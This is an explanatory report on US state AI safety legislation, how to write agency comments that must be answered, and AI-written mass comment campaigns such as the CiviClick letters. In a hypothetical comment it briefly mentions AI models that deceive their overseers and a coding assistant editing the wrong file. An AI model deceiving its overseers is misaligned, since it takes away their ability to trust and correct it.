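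The final deal used California's text as its base, but Gounardes and Bores won back several provisions:

- Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough to trigger the duty. Hochul had proposed 15 days and only confirmed incidents.
- Safety plans must describe in detail how a company will "handle" risks, where California asks how it "approaches" them.
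- A new state office oversees the law and can write rules.

New York's AI safety bill lost its ban on releasing unsafe models before it became law, and its fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the final version dropped the requirement for companies to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. The law also no longer covers distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one.

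The deal also changed who has to comply. The June version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, while the final version applies its heavier duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. City & State points out that the June test would have covered Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenues. MultiState thinks both tests cover the most advanced developers.

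Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025 and the promised second bill on 27 March 2026, according to DWT. The second bill repealed the entire article that legislators had passed and replaced it with a new one, so the June 2025 version is not a reliable guide to the law.

Gounardes and Bores both called the result a victory. Gounardes described the law as the strongest in the country, and Bores said they had shown S.B. 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but a first step.

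### The independent audit in four bills

All four bills included an independent audit provision at some point, though they differed in what the audits would check and who would see the results.

| Bill | What the auditor would check | Who would see the report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047 | Compliance with the bill | Public, with redactions; attorney general in full on request | Vetoed, September 2024 |
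| RAISE Act, March 2025 | Compliance with the bill's safety duties, every year | Public, with redactions; attorney general in full on request | Gone before passage in June 2025 |
| S.B. 53, July 2025 | Whether the company followed its own safety plan, and whether the plan was clear enough to tell, every year from 2030 | Attorney general, in summary | Removed by September 2025 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Compliance with the law's framework section, every year from 2028 | Public, with redactions | Signed, July 2026 |

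Supporters cared about auditors because these laws mostly require companies to describe and follow their own safety plans. Without an auditor, a state relies largely on whistleblowers and what the company publishes. The July 2025 version of S.B. 53 would also have required the auditor to identify any promise too vague to check.

The main objection to requiring audits was that there were few qualified auditors, no agreed standards and little access to the models. Commenters had warned of these problems in response to a draft of the governor's expert report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that a legal requirement, delayed until 2030, would help create a market for audits. It compared companies that assess themselves with students who grade their own exams.

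The committee also mistakenly cited the passage of the RAISE Act as evidence that audits mattered, and described audits as the biggest difference between the New York bill and S.B. 53. It linked to an earlier print of the RAISE Act, but the version that New York had passed a month before had no audit requirement. According to the bill history on Open States, the earlier print is from 3 June 2025 and the final one is from 9 June, three days before the Senate voted. If the committee read the earlier print correctly, the requirement was removed between those two dates.

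The committee's September analysis attributes the removal of California's audit to opposition in general. The letters it published do not show who objected, because the coalition wrote its July letter before the committee added the audit and its September letter after the audit had been removed. The July analysis had used the experts' phrase "trust but verify" to argue for audits. In September, Anthropic wrote that S.B. 53 put the same phrase into practice through disclosure requirements, although the audit was no longer in the bill.

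Illinois's law shows that an audit requirement can be enacted. Its legislators could add an audit to text that California and New York had already adopted, and large developers were already publishing the frameworks that auditors would check. Those advantages, which earlier legislators lacked, probably helped, though they may not fully explain why the audit requirement survived. The law uses the same revenue test as California's and New York's, so the same large companies should face audits from 2028, even though neither of those states requires them. Supporters of RAISE Act 2.0 are trying to add annual audits in New York.

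### The federal drafts

A federal law could undo much of this if it preempted state rules, including Illinois's audit requirement. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act after the reactions to their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that had no bill number and could not receive votes or formal amendments. The FRONTIER Act is a separate bill, not a later version of that draft. It has not settled the preemption question, and by November the two members still had not agreed on whether states could keep stronger laws.

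On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had written and been sharing in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require organisations that evaluate AI models to have a licence. The government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

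Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, largely because of its court test. An official would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, which is difficult for a model not yet in wide use, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Unlicensed evaluators raise the same question as the state audits, because a company could choose a friendly or inexperienced one unless the law set other standards for independence and skill.

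There is a case for each term. A court hearing protects developers from officials who might block a model for political reasons. Licensing could slow the growth of a profession that is already short of qualified people, and that shortage was the main objection to audits in California. On preemption, Anthropic told California's legislators in 2025 that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level", but it supported S.B. 53 because it did not expect Washington to act soon. The argument also serves the company's interests, since following one rule instead of several saves money.

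Anthropic replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. The promised change addressed the complaint about state laws but left the court test and the evaluators as they were. The leak also let critics object to the wording before a member of Congress introduced the bill, much as a public draft would have.

### Did compromise win rules or remove them?

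S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53 support the view that compromise got rules enacted. They shared an author and two of their three sponsors, and reached the same governor a year apart. Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which included a release ban, an outside audit and a state board, and signed S.B. 53, which mostly required disclosure. The comparison is imperfect, because the expert report came out between the two bills and a leading developer backed S.B. 53. New York offers stronger evidence, because Hochul reportedly threatened a veto and proposed California's text as her opening offer. Enacted laws have also become the starting point for stronger ones. New York shortened California's reporting deadline, and Illinois added an outside audit requirement.

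Critics can answer that legislators removed the provisions that would have changed what companies do. S.B. 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited releasing a dangerously unsafe model. The laws in force require a developer to explain its approach to risk and then follow it. Supporters of S.B. 53 made a similar point in its favour. The sponsors described its requirements as minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily, and Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise existing practice.

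Making a voluntary practice compulsory still has some value. Anthropic argued that competition could otherwise push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. But S.B. 53 only partly prevents this, because a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state would have little power to stop the change.

The two readings fit different provisions. Two governors refused to sign a ban on releasing unsafe models, so sponsors who insisted on one would probably have ended up with no law. The case for giving up California's audit is much weaker. The committee passed the bill 10–0 after agreeing to add the audit, companies would have had more than four years to prepare, and the legislative analyses mention no veto threat over it. Wiener may have known of private objections, and Illinois's success a year later is not proof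 of what Newsom would have signed in 2025. The narrower definition of an incident is even harder to defend, because under it the state received no report of the first serious case.

Before negotiations start, sponsors can decide which provisions they would give up. They can then ask anyone who demands a cut to name the provision and give the reason in writing. Written reasons would help sponsors distinguish a governor's firm refusal from a trade group's opening request, and would leave a better record for the next state that takes up the bill.

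## Writing a comment that an agency has to answer

An agency must answer significant comments but does not have to agree with them. If it gives no proper answer, a court can strike down the rule. A commenter is therefore writing both for the officials, who may change the rule, and for a judge, who may later review their reasons for not changing it.

### The duty to answer

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the "relevant matter presented" and to publish a concise statement of a rule's basis and purpose, but it does not explicitly require them to answer comments. Lower-court judges derived that duty from the Act's wording, mostly in the 1970s, because nobody can tell whether an agency considered an objection it never mentioned. *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, notes that the Supreme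 Court mentioned the duty in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* in 2015 and took it for granted in 2024.

The classic case is *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977). The Food and Drug Administration proposed requiring processors to heat smoked fish to a high temperature to prevent botulism. Commenters objected that the heat would make some fish unsellable, and suggested separate requirements for each species. The agency issued the rule without answering them, and an appeals court refused to enforce it against a whitefish processor.

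*Home Box Office v. FCC*, also from 1977, limited this duty to comments that would matter to the decision if true and would require a change in the proposal if adopted. "This rule will hurt innovation" fails because it gives the agency nothing to change. A commenter does not need a large organisation to pass the test. In 2019 Douglas Carlson, who represented himself, persuaded an appeals court to overturn a rise in the price of a stamp from 50 to 55 cents. The court found that the Postal Regulatory Commission had not properly answered his objections.

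States have their own procedure laws, and some are stricter. California agencies must summarise each objection or recommendation about a proposed rule, then describe the change they made or give reasons for making none. New York agencies must write an assessment of comments that explains why they rejected any significant alternatives.

### Ohio v. EPA

The most important recent case is the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The EPA planned to reject 23 states' plans for controlling ozone that drifts into other states and to impose a single federal plan. To decide how much power plants and factories had to cut emissions, it looked for the point at which extra spending would bring little further improvement downwind. It calculated this for all 23 states together.

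Commenters warned that the EPA's rejections of the state plans were legally weak and that some states might drop out of the federal plan. One commenter, the Air Stewardship Coalition, wrote that the agency would then have to "conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution". The EPA responded in its final rule with a severability provision, which kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. Courts then put the rejections on hold for 12 states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address.

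Five justices suspended the plan for the states and companies that had sued. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the EPA had known about the problem, "but awareness is not itself an explanation". The EPA had never explained why the same controls would still be cost-effective with far fewer states in the plan. It published a fuller explanation after the Court heard the case, but the justices would not consider it, because the Clean Air Act limits judges to the record that existed when the agency issued the rule. FDLI's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* points out that the majority found only that the EPA had not explained its analysis, not that the analysis was wrong.

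The decision was a preliminary judgment about who would probably win, and four justices dissented. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a dissent summarised by Cooley PubCo (2024), read the same comments as complaints about timing, because the EPA had proposed the federal plan before it finished rejecting the state ones. The EPA had answered that complaint by saying that it had worked in this order before. In Barrett's view, nobody had raised the cost-effectiveness problem with the "reasonable specificity" that the Clean Air Act requires. Gorsuch thought it was enough that the agency had notice of the objection in substance.

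A clearer comment would have prevented most of this argument. Someone could have written, "If fewer states take part, the cost-effective level of control may change, and the EPA must recalculate it." In *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule*, the law firm Sidley concludes that commenters should challenge an agency's factual assumptions while the comment period is open. Most proposed rules depend on a few such assumptions. A rule on AI incidents, for example, might assume a certain number of reports a year, or that developers can detect an incident on the day it happens.

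### Objections nobody raised, and rules nobody expected

Courts generally refuse to hear objections that nobody raised in time. The leading case is *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), in which advocacy groups challenged safety rules for Mexican trucks entering the United States because the department had not studied other ways to limit the trucks' environmental harm. The Supreme Court held that the groups had forfeited this argument because their comments had not identified any alternatives to the proposed rules. Judges sometimes make an exception for a flaw so obvious that the agency should have seen it unprompted, and they generally let a challenger rely on an objection someone else raised. How strictly they apply the requirement depends on the statute and the court.

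The logical outgrowth requirement protects people from being surprised by a final rule, so anyone affected should be able to tell from the proposal that they need to comment. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Labor Department had proposed to bring some home-care workers under minimum wage law but then decided to leave them out. The Supreme Court accepted this because people who read a proposal should realise that the agency may reject it.

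In *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985), an appeals court held that the Agriculture Department had not given chocolate makers fair warning before it removed flavoured milk from a food programme for women and young children. When the department proposed changes to the programme, it had discussed the sugar in cereals and juice. It removed flavoured milk after commenters complained about it.

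Under these cases, people who like a proposal still need to file comments, because the agency can drop any part of it and they may want to challenge that decision. Someone who wants a provision that the proposal gave no hint of should tie it to a question the agency asked, or ask for a second proposal. Otherwise, even if the agency willingly adopts the provision, an opponent could get it overturned for lack of notice.

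### Reading the proposal and choosing what to contest

A federal proposal has a long preamble that gives the agency's reasons and a much shorter regulatory text that will bind people. It helps to read the regulatory text first and list who must do what, by when, and with what penalty. The preamble then explains why the agency chose each obligation, what evidence it relied on and what it wants to know. Agencies often scatter numbered questions through the preamble, and the EPA advises commenters to answer them and to cite the section number of any provision they discuss. The docket usually also holds the cost estimate and the studies behind the rule, which contain many of the important assumptions.

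A commenter who objects to 15 things makes it easy for the agency to concede the least important ones. A commenter does better to pick two or three obligations where a change would matter, the agency has the power to make it, and the commenter knows something the officials don't.

In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro examined 12 federal rules from seven agencies, each rule with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Commenters raised 708 separate issues, and the agencies made changes on 42% of them.

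| What the commenter raised | How often the agency agreed |
|---|---|
| A request to clarify the wording | 54% |
| A request for a substantive change | 38% |
| An economic argument | 29% |
| A legal argument | 14% |

Agencies turned down 65% of requests for stricter rules and 59% of requests for looser ones, a fairly small difference. One reason to be sceptical of form letters is that agencies were no more likely to agree when several commenters raised the same issue, though they did write longer answers.

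Requests for clarification probably succeed more often because the agency gives up little by granting them. Shapiro also suggests that agencies may propose more than they want so that they can appear responsive later, or may look for minor points to concede. If so, some of the 38% were changes that officials had expected to make anyway. He chose large rules that had good data on costs and benefits, so the results might differ for a small state rule on AI reporting.

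Clarifications are still worth asking for. The answer to a question of wording, such as whether an "incident" includes an event during testing, could determine whether a developer files two reports a year or two hundred. A commenter can list such questions separately so the agency can settle them without reopening the main dispute.

A narrow request for a substantive change can succeed too. In 2022 Medicare, the federal health insurer, proposed limits on coverage of certain Alzheimer's drugs that would have excluded people with Down syndrome. Medicare removed that exclusion after families and caregivers asked it to, according to *A review of public comments*. Their campaign was large, but they also asked for a change Medicare could make by deleting one condition.

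### Authority, replacement text and evidence

Each objection should begin with the agency's legal authority. A commenter can quote the statutory words the agency relies on and explain why the obligation fits them or goes beyond them. Judging by Shapiro's 14% figure, this will rarely persuade the agency, which would often have to abandon a provision if it agreed. But agencies gave legal comments their longest answers, and a judge will read those answers. Supporters should make the legal case as well, since the agency may borrow it for the final rule.

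A legal objection does not need to sound like a threat. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, coded 300 comments by companies and interest groups on 30 rules from six financial regulators. About 80% of the comments only gave information. Threats to involve the courts or Congress were rare, and richer organisations made them no more often than poorer ones. Financial regulators may get more deference from judges than other agencies, so commenters on other agencies' rules may make threats more often.

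The comment should then offer replacement text that fits the proposal's numbering and definitions, so that an official could paste it in, along with a reason that the agency could repeat in its final statement. Dwidar and Thomas, in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, cite several earlier studies in which officials sought suggested wording from comments and copied it verbatim. If a commenter only complains, officials are left to write the fix themselves, and the commenter may like their version even less.

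Outsiders can add most by supplying evidence. Topazian, McGinty and Hearne surveyed former EPA regulators for a 2024 study. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health* reports that the regulators valued data, technical recommendations and a strong scientific case. They advised scientists to choose substance over volume, to supply information that officials would struggle to find, and to stay within their own expertise. EDGI, a group that monitors environmental agencies, likewise says in its guide *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* that agencies respond particularly to new data. The survey relies on the memories of officials from a single agency, and few officials would say that pressure moved them more than evidence did. But their advice fits the law, since an agency takes a legal risk if it ignores new data that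 contradicts its assumptions.

Agencies also discard much of the evidence they screen. In one review of the chemical diisobutyl phthalate, reviewers started with 1,184 papers and kept 19. Reviewers often drop a study because its authors didn't report assigning samples at random or scoring results blind, even if they did. So someone who sends an agency test results for an AI model should give the model's version, the tasks, the number of runs and the rule for counting a failure.

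The EPA asks commenters to explain cost estimates in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. It generally ignores material that a commenter only links to, so studies have to be attached. A company that needs to use confidential business information should never submit it through the public website. It has to send the agency a marked copy by another route and file a public version without the confidential information. Other agencies have similar rules, which each notice explains.

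The argument ends with a response to the agency's likely objection. That objection can usually be found in the preamble, where the agency gives its reason for the provision. If a comment doesn't address that reason, officials can dismiss it by restating the benefit it ignored. A comment is much harder to dismiss if it shows how the replacement text would keep most of that benefit.

### Who should sign

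There is better evidence for recruiting allies than for hiring someone with connections. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), political scientist Maraam Dwidar describes her study of about 350 rules that some 90 federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. She used plagiarism software to measure how much wording a coalition's comment shared with the final rule. Coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group, shared significantly more. She found no such advantage for coalitions that were bipartisan, included businesses or had more money.

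Dwidar thinks that varied groups produce better information, and that busy officials take their agreement as a sign that a proposal is credible. Another possible explanation is that organisations that disagree about most things can only sign a moderate request, and agencies may find moderate requests easier to accept. Either way, a safety group would do well to find an insurer or a hospital association that wants the same specific change.

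Hiring former officials did not seem to help interest groups get their wording into final rules. Dwidar and Thomas collected the 1,849 comments that a sample of 50 groups filed on 1,674 proposed rules between 2000 and 2016. Of the groups' 749 lobbyists, 418 had worked for the federal government. They counted the words in phrases of six words or more that appeared in both a comment and the final rule, and allowed for the length of each comment and for wording it shared with the original proposal. Groups with a higher share of former officials among their lobbyists had no more of their wording in final rules.

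Only 49 of the lobbyists came from federal agencies, so the study could easily have missed an effect specific to them. The measure also can't detect ideas that officials adopted in their own words, or comments that stopped a rule. Dwidar and Thomas acknowledge that former officials may do most of their work before a proposal appears. A group with a small budget can at least conclude that it doesn't need a former official to write its comment.

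Longer comments shared more wording with final rules in both studies. Dwidar said this is partly because a longer text has more words to match. It may also be because long comments tend to contain data and analysis, so the pattern is not a reason to pad a comment.

### Filing and replying

A comment needs the right docket number, and the EPA warns that it cannot consider comments that are misdirected because they lack one. Agencies may read late comments but usually don't have to. A commenter who needs more time should ask for an extension early and give a reason, such as a study the agency has not yet released.

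The EPA may now use AI to sort comments, pick out the substantive ones and summarise them, although it says that people supervise the process and write the responses. This makes clear structure more valuable. Giving each request its own heading, and stating the request in the first sentence beneath it, makes it less likely that the software or an official will miss it.

Some agencies add a reply period after the first round of comments. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), where state attorneys general have filed comments on AI, normally does this. Replies are useful for testing an opponent's figures and pointing out where opponents agree. They are a poor place for a new argument, because others will have no chance to answer it and the agency may disregard it.

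Most agencies have no separate round for replying to other comments. Commenters can get some of the same benefit by watching the docket and answering early filings before the deadline. Large organisations know this and often file on the last day, which leaves others little time to respond.

### A vague objection, rewritten

Suppose a federal AI office has a statute that lets it require reports "necessary to identify serious risks to the public". The office, the statute and all the figures here are invented. The office proposes this rule:

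> § 5.2. A developer shall send the Office a full written report of each safety incident within 24 hours. "Safety incident" means any unexpected behavior of a covered model.

The office estimates that each developer will file 20 reports a year and spend nine hours on each, at $110 an hour, for a total of $19,800. A mid-sized developer drafts this comment:

> We have serious concerns about the proposal. The definition is far too broad, the deadline is unrealistic and the costs would be enormous. We urge the Office to reconsider and to work with industry on a more balanced approach.

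All of this may be true, but the office could answer it in one sentence by saying that it has considered the burden and finds it reasonable. Here is the same objection after a rewrite:

> **Section 5.2: definition and deadline.** We ask the Office to narrow the definition of "safety incident" and to divide the report into two stages. The Act allows the Office to require reports "necessary to identify serious risks to the public", but the proposal does not explain why a report of every unexpected behavior is necessary for that purpose. The estimate of 20 reports a year is too low. From April 1 to June 30 we logged 1,300 events that meet the proposed definition, such as a coding assistant editing the wrong file. Appendix A contains the log and our method of sorting it. At that rate we would file 5,200 reports a year, which would cost us about $5.1 million using the Office's own figures for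 hours and wages. Six of the 1,300 events involved unauthorized access to a computer system or a risk of injury. We propose this text: "(a) 'Safety incident' means an event in which a covered model enters a computer system without authorization, or causes or nearly causes bodily injury. (b) A developer shall notify the Office within 24 hours after it has reason to believe that a safety incident has occurred, and shall send a full report within 15 days." We would expect about 24 incidents a year, which would cost about $29,000 at two hours for each notice and nine for each report. To track other unexpected behavior, the Office could require a quarterly count by category, which we estimate would take 40 hours a quarter and cost $17,600 a year. The Office may be concerned that minor events give early warning of serious ones, and quarterly counts would reveal such trends. If it is also concerned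 that developers will label serious events as minor, it could require them to keep their logs for two years and produce them on request.

| Change | What the developer gains |
|---|---|
| Section number and a specific request | The comment reaches the right staff and identifies something to change |
| Statutory wording | The legal objection is on record if the developer later sues |
| Log and arithmetic | The office has to defend an estimate that may be too low by a factor of 260 |
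| Replacement text | Officials can adopt it directly, or edit it |
| Quarterly counts | The office has a middle option, and a judge may ask why it rejected that option |
| Answer to the likely objection | The office can't reply merely by pointing to the value of early warning |

The developer accepts two of the office's three figures, the nine hours and the $110, and disputes only the number of reports. This limits the argument to the figure where it can answer the office's guess with evidence.

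One weakness of the comment is that its log covers one company for 13 weeks, and the company sorted the entries itself. Another is that its replacement definition leaves out stolen model weights and models that deceive their overseers. A safety group could support the two-stage report and the quarterly counts but propose a wider definition, and list real incidents that the developer's version would miss.

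The office could also keep its original text and explain that it wants every event reported, that developers can send the reports automatically from their logs, and that each one would then take seconds instead of nine hours. If the record supported that explanation, the office would have met its duty, and the developer would probably lose on this point in court.

### When the agency rejects the comment

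A rejected comment and the agency's answer to it both stay in the record. If someone sues, judges generally look only at the reasons the agency gave at the time, as they did in *Ohio*. A pointed question can therefore force an agency to commit to a reason that turns out to be weak.

A plaintiff can rely on a comment that someone else filed. The majority in *Ohio* relied on filings by a trade coalition, a cement association and several state agencies to show that the EPA had notice. This matters to safety groups because a plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury, and an advocacy group may not be able to show that a weak AI rule injured it. A state or an injured person might be able to show an injury, and could then rely on the group's comment.

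Supporters of regulation have won by showing that an agency ignored an alternative. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), insurers challenged the repeal of a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The government had concluded that automatic belts would do little good, but the Supreme Court held that it also had to consider requiring airbags alone. An agency that repeals an AI rule would face the same test. Supporters should still file their evidence again in the repeal proceeding rather than count on officials to look up the old docket.

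Companies have one advantage over the public in these cases. The justices in *Ohio* gave weight to compliance costs that nobody could recover later, and Sidley reads the decision as establishing that such costs can justify suspending a rule. The people a rule would protect usually face harm that is less certain and more widely spread, so they have more trouble getting an emergency order.

Winning in court may also only delay a rule. Judges who find an agency's explanation inadequate normally send the rule back, and the agency can reissue it with better reasons. But the delay can last into the next administration, which may not want the rule.

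Among the financial regulators that Libgober and Rashin studied, organisations that sued had almost always commented first, and those comments had always raised the legal threat. Only a very small fraction of such threats led to a lawsuit.

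## Form letters and AI-written comments

Most comments that federal agencies receive come from mass comment campaigns and contain no data or suggested wording for the rule. AI tools now let an organiser give every supporter a differently worded letter at almost no cost.

### Why groups organise campaigns

In 2015 EPA head Gina McCarthy told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on a rule about which rivers and wetlands federal law protects, and that 87.1% supported it. About 90% of the comments came from campaigns, mostly by environmental groups such as Earthjustice and the Sierra Club. The letters gave McCarthy a figure to use against the rule's critics. Balla, Beck and colleagues recount the episode in *Lost in the Flood?* and add that some groups may care less about the rule than about recruiting members and raising money.

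Few campaigns are that large. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), a summary by one of the study's authors, reports a median of 408 letters per EPA campaign. The average is 10,487 because a few huge campaigns pull it up. The letters average 223 words and mostly ask for a stronger or weaker rule without explaining how to write one.

The EPA labels form letters as a mass mailing, posts only one sample with the sponsor's name and the number received, and usually answers them together in the document that responds to comments.

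### Do campaigns change rules?

Balla and colleagues studied 22 major EPA rules proposed in 2012 or later and finished by January 2017. The rules drew 1,049 comment campaigns, including 363 on the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from power stations. The researchers compared the campaigns with a sample of ordinary comments from companies and organisations, checking how the EPA responded to each and whether the final rule changed in the direction the commenter wanted on five points, such as who had to comply and by when.

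| | Campaigns | Comments from companies and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| EPA acknowledged it | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references in the EPA's response | 3 | 14 |
| Requests consistent with changes in the final rule | 26% | 42% |

The EPA noticed campaigns about as often as other comments but discussed them much less, and its final rules matched the campaigns' requests less often. Balla and colleagues don't claim that the form of the letters caused the difference. Campaigns mostly asked for stricter rules, while companies often asked for lighter requirements or later deadlines, which may be easier to grant.

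In *Policy Influence*, the political scientist Judge-Lord argues that it makes little sense to compare the influence of technical comments with that of form letters, because a group can use both for the same purpose. The Sierra Club's lawyers, for example, file a long technical comment while its online organisers collect form letters. Judge-Lord instead took a random sample of rules and asked whether each coalition got what it wanted, and whether coalitions with more public support did better.

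There was little sign that the campaigns helped. That could be because groups run them mainly when they expect to lose, in which case a campaign that helps a little would still look useless in the data.

Judge-Lord did find signs that public campaigns can influence rules indirectly, through Congress. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when groups mobilised the public, and coalitions with more legislators behind them won more often. But legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns. A safety group that mobilises the public may therefore attract legislators who help its opponents. It would do better to pick a few members of Congress who already agree with it, and ask supporters in their districts to write to them as well as to the agency.

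Another part of the same research, *Public Pressure*, used software similar to a plagiarism detector to match millions of comments from 2005 to 2020 with the groups behind them. It found that 100 organisations had mobilised more than 80% of the comments. Most of these organisations were public interest groups. "Astroturf", meaning a campaign that fakes grassroots support, was rare and appeared almost only when a large public interest campaign was already running on the other side. The data end before chatbots came into wide use, so astroturf may have become more common since.

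### The Southern California letters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 to reject two rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules would have set sales targets for manufacturers and put fees on gas appliances. District staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

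Before the vote, the district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda get only a few comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

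District staff had become suspicious. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff contacted 172 of the named senders and only five replied. Two confirmed sending a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

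Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, denied that AI had written the letters, though the company offers AI letter-writing and uses it in other campaigns. Clevinger suggested that the three people might have forgotten, and cited confidentiality agreements when asked how the company had found and contacted the senders. The company had earlier said it reached over half a million people in the region. 20,000 letters would be about one for every 25 of them, so the total alone doesn't show that any were false. Advocacy platforms also often send supporters' letters from their own address.

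Three out of five is not a reliable estimate of the share of letters that were false, because someone surprised to hear about a letter may be more likely to reply than someone who remembers sending it. The district drew no conclusion about the whole batch.

It is just as hard to tell whether the letters changed the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the letters almost certainly had. Klink said in a sponsored article that they made "a massive difference", but consultants have an interest in saying so. Many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, which a supporter of the rules wrote after watching the hearing.

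Those citizens may have been real, though. Despite its headline, Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the first version of the Los Angeles Times story, describes other pressures on the board. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Klink also counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so any one of these pressures could have decided it.

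### Calls for an investigation, and two new laws

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the comments, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, which had backed the rules, called the comments AI-generated, although CiviClick had denied this. The officials also asked for an investigation of a campaign against air rules in the Bay Area, where ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written letters sent in their names. The group behind that campaign also denied using AI.

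Takemura reported in mid-March that nobody had opened a formal investigation. In late August the Sierra Club was still calling for action against anyone who had broken the law. The district's board had sent the rules back to a committee and by March had not set a date to reconsider them.

Legislators moved faster. California's existing bot law covers attempts to sell something or influence an election, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so it did not clearly apply to letters to a regulator. Senator Christopher Cabaldon cited the Los Angeles Times story in introducing S.B. 1159. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), the bill passed its last votes 74–0 and 37–0. The governor signed it on 30 September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the law bans knowingly using AI to "falsely represent that a natural person"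 contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send no more than an ordinary person would.

CiviClick says it supports the law and already complies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). That is consistent with its denial, because the ban applies only to AI. A company that used a mailing list and a template to put a stranger's name on a letter would not break this law. The ban also has no penalty of its own. Agencies may use certain tools to detect AI, but the standard the law cites comes from a 2024 California law on AI-generated images, video and audio, so it will be little help with an email.

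A second law, A.B. 1736, which the governor signed in July, addresses the problem more directly. It bars companies that employ lobbyists from faking public support or opposition, or from using people's names without permission in messages to state officials (California Assembly Elections Committee, 2026). Lobbyists and lobbying firms were already banned from faking support, according to the committee's analysis, *AB 1736* (2026). Both bans apply whether or not AI is used. But an air district is a regional body, so A.B. 1736 may not protect its board from the same kind of campaign.

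### What cheap drafting changes

People were faking comments long before chatbots. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments in the FCC's 2017 net neutrality proceeding were fake. Campaigns funded by broadband companies submitted more than 8 million of them under real people's names, and a college student who supported net neutrality submitted more than 7 million under invented names.

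AI makes form letters harder to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early text generator, far weaker than today's, to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal website received on the plan. Weiss asked people to tell his comments from human ones, and they did no better than chance. He then withdrew the comments.

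AI writing tools mostly help honest commenters. A nurse with something to report about a hospital's AI system can get help finding the right section of a proposal, organising the point and translating it into English. That used to take a lawyer or a well-staffed organisation. The main danger is that the tool invents a study or misquotes the rule, and an official who finds one false citation has reason to doubt the rest of the comment.

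Agencies can use software to group letters by shared wording, but it works badly when 20,000 AI-written letters make the same argument in different words. Reading them at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one person. The agency can't just discard them, because its duty to answer a significant comment depends on the comment's content. A company that wanted to delay a rule could exploit this by sending thousands of long, plausible letters.

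Agencies can use AI of their own to group letters by argument instead of wording, as the EPA now may. But the software may group a letter containing new evidence with thousands that merely resemble it. Staff can check for this by reading a random sample from each group, along with any letter that contains figures or an attachment.

AI-written comments also make a large number of letters weaker evidence of public feeling. Judge-Lord argues that campaigns show officials how many people care enough to act. That argument holds only if real people chose to act, and many varied, well-written letters no longer show that they did.

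### Advice from the Administrative Conference

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, addressed these problems in 2021 in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. Its advice is not binding, and it treats the three kinds of comment differently:

- **Mass comments:** agencies should use software to find duplicates and may post one example of identical letters, but should give the public a way to see all of them.
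- **Computer-generated comments:** agencies should flag them or store them separately where feasible, and should consider tests that check whether a sender is human.
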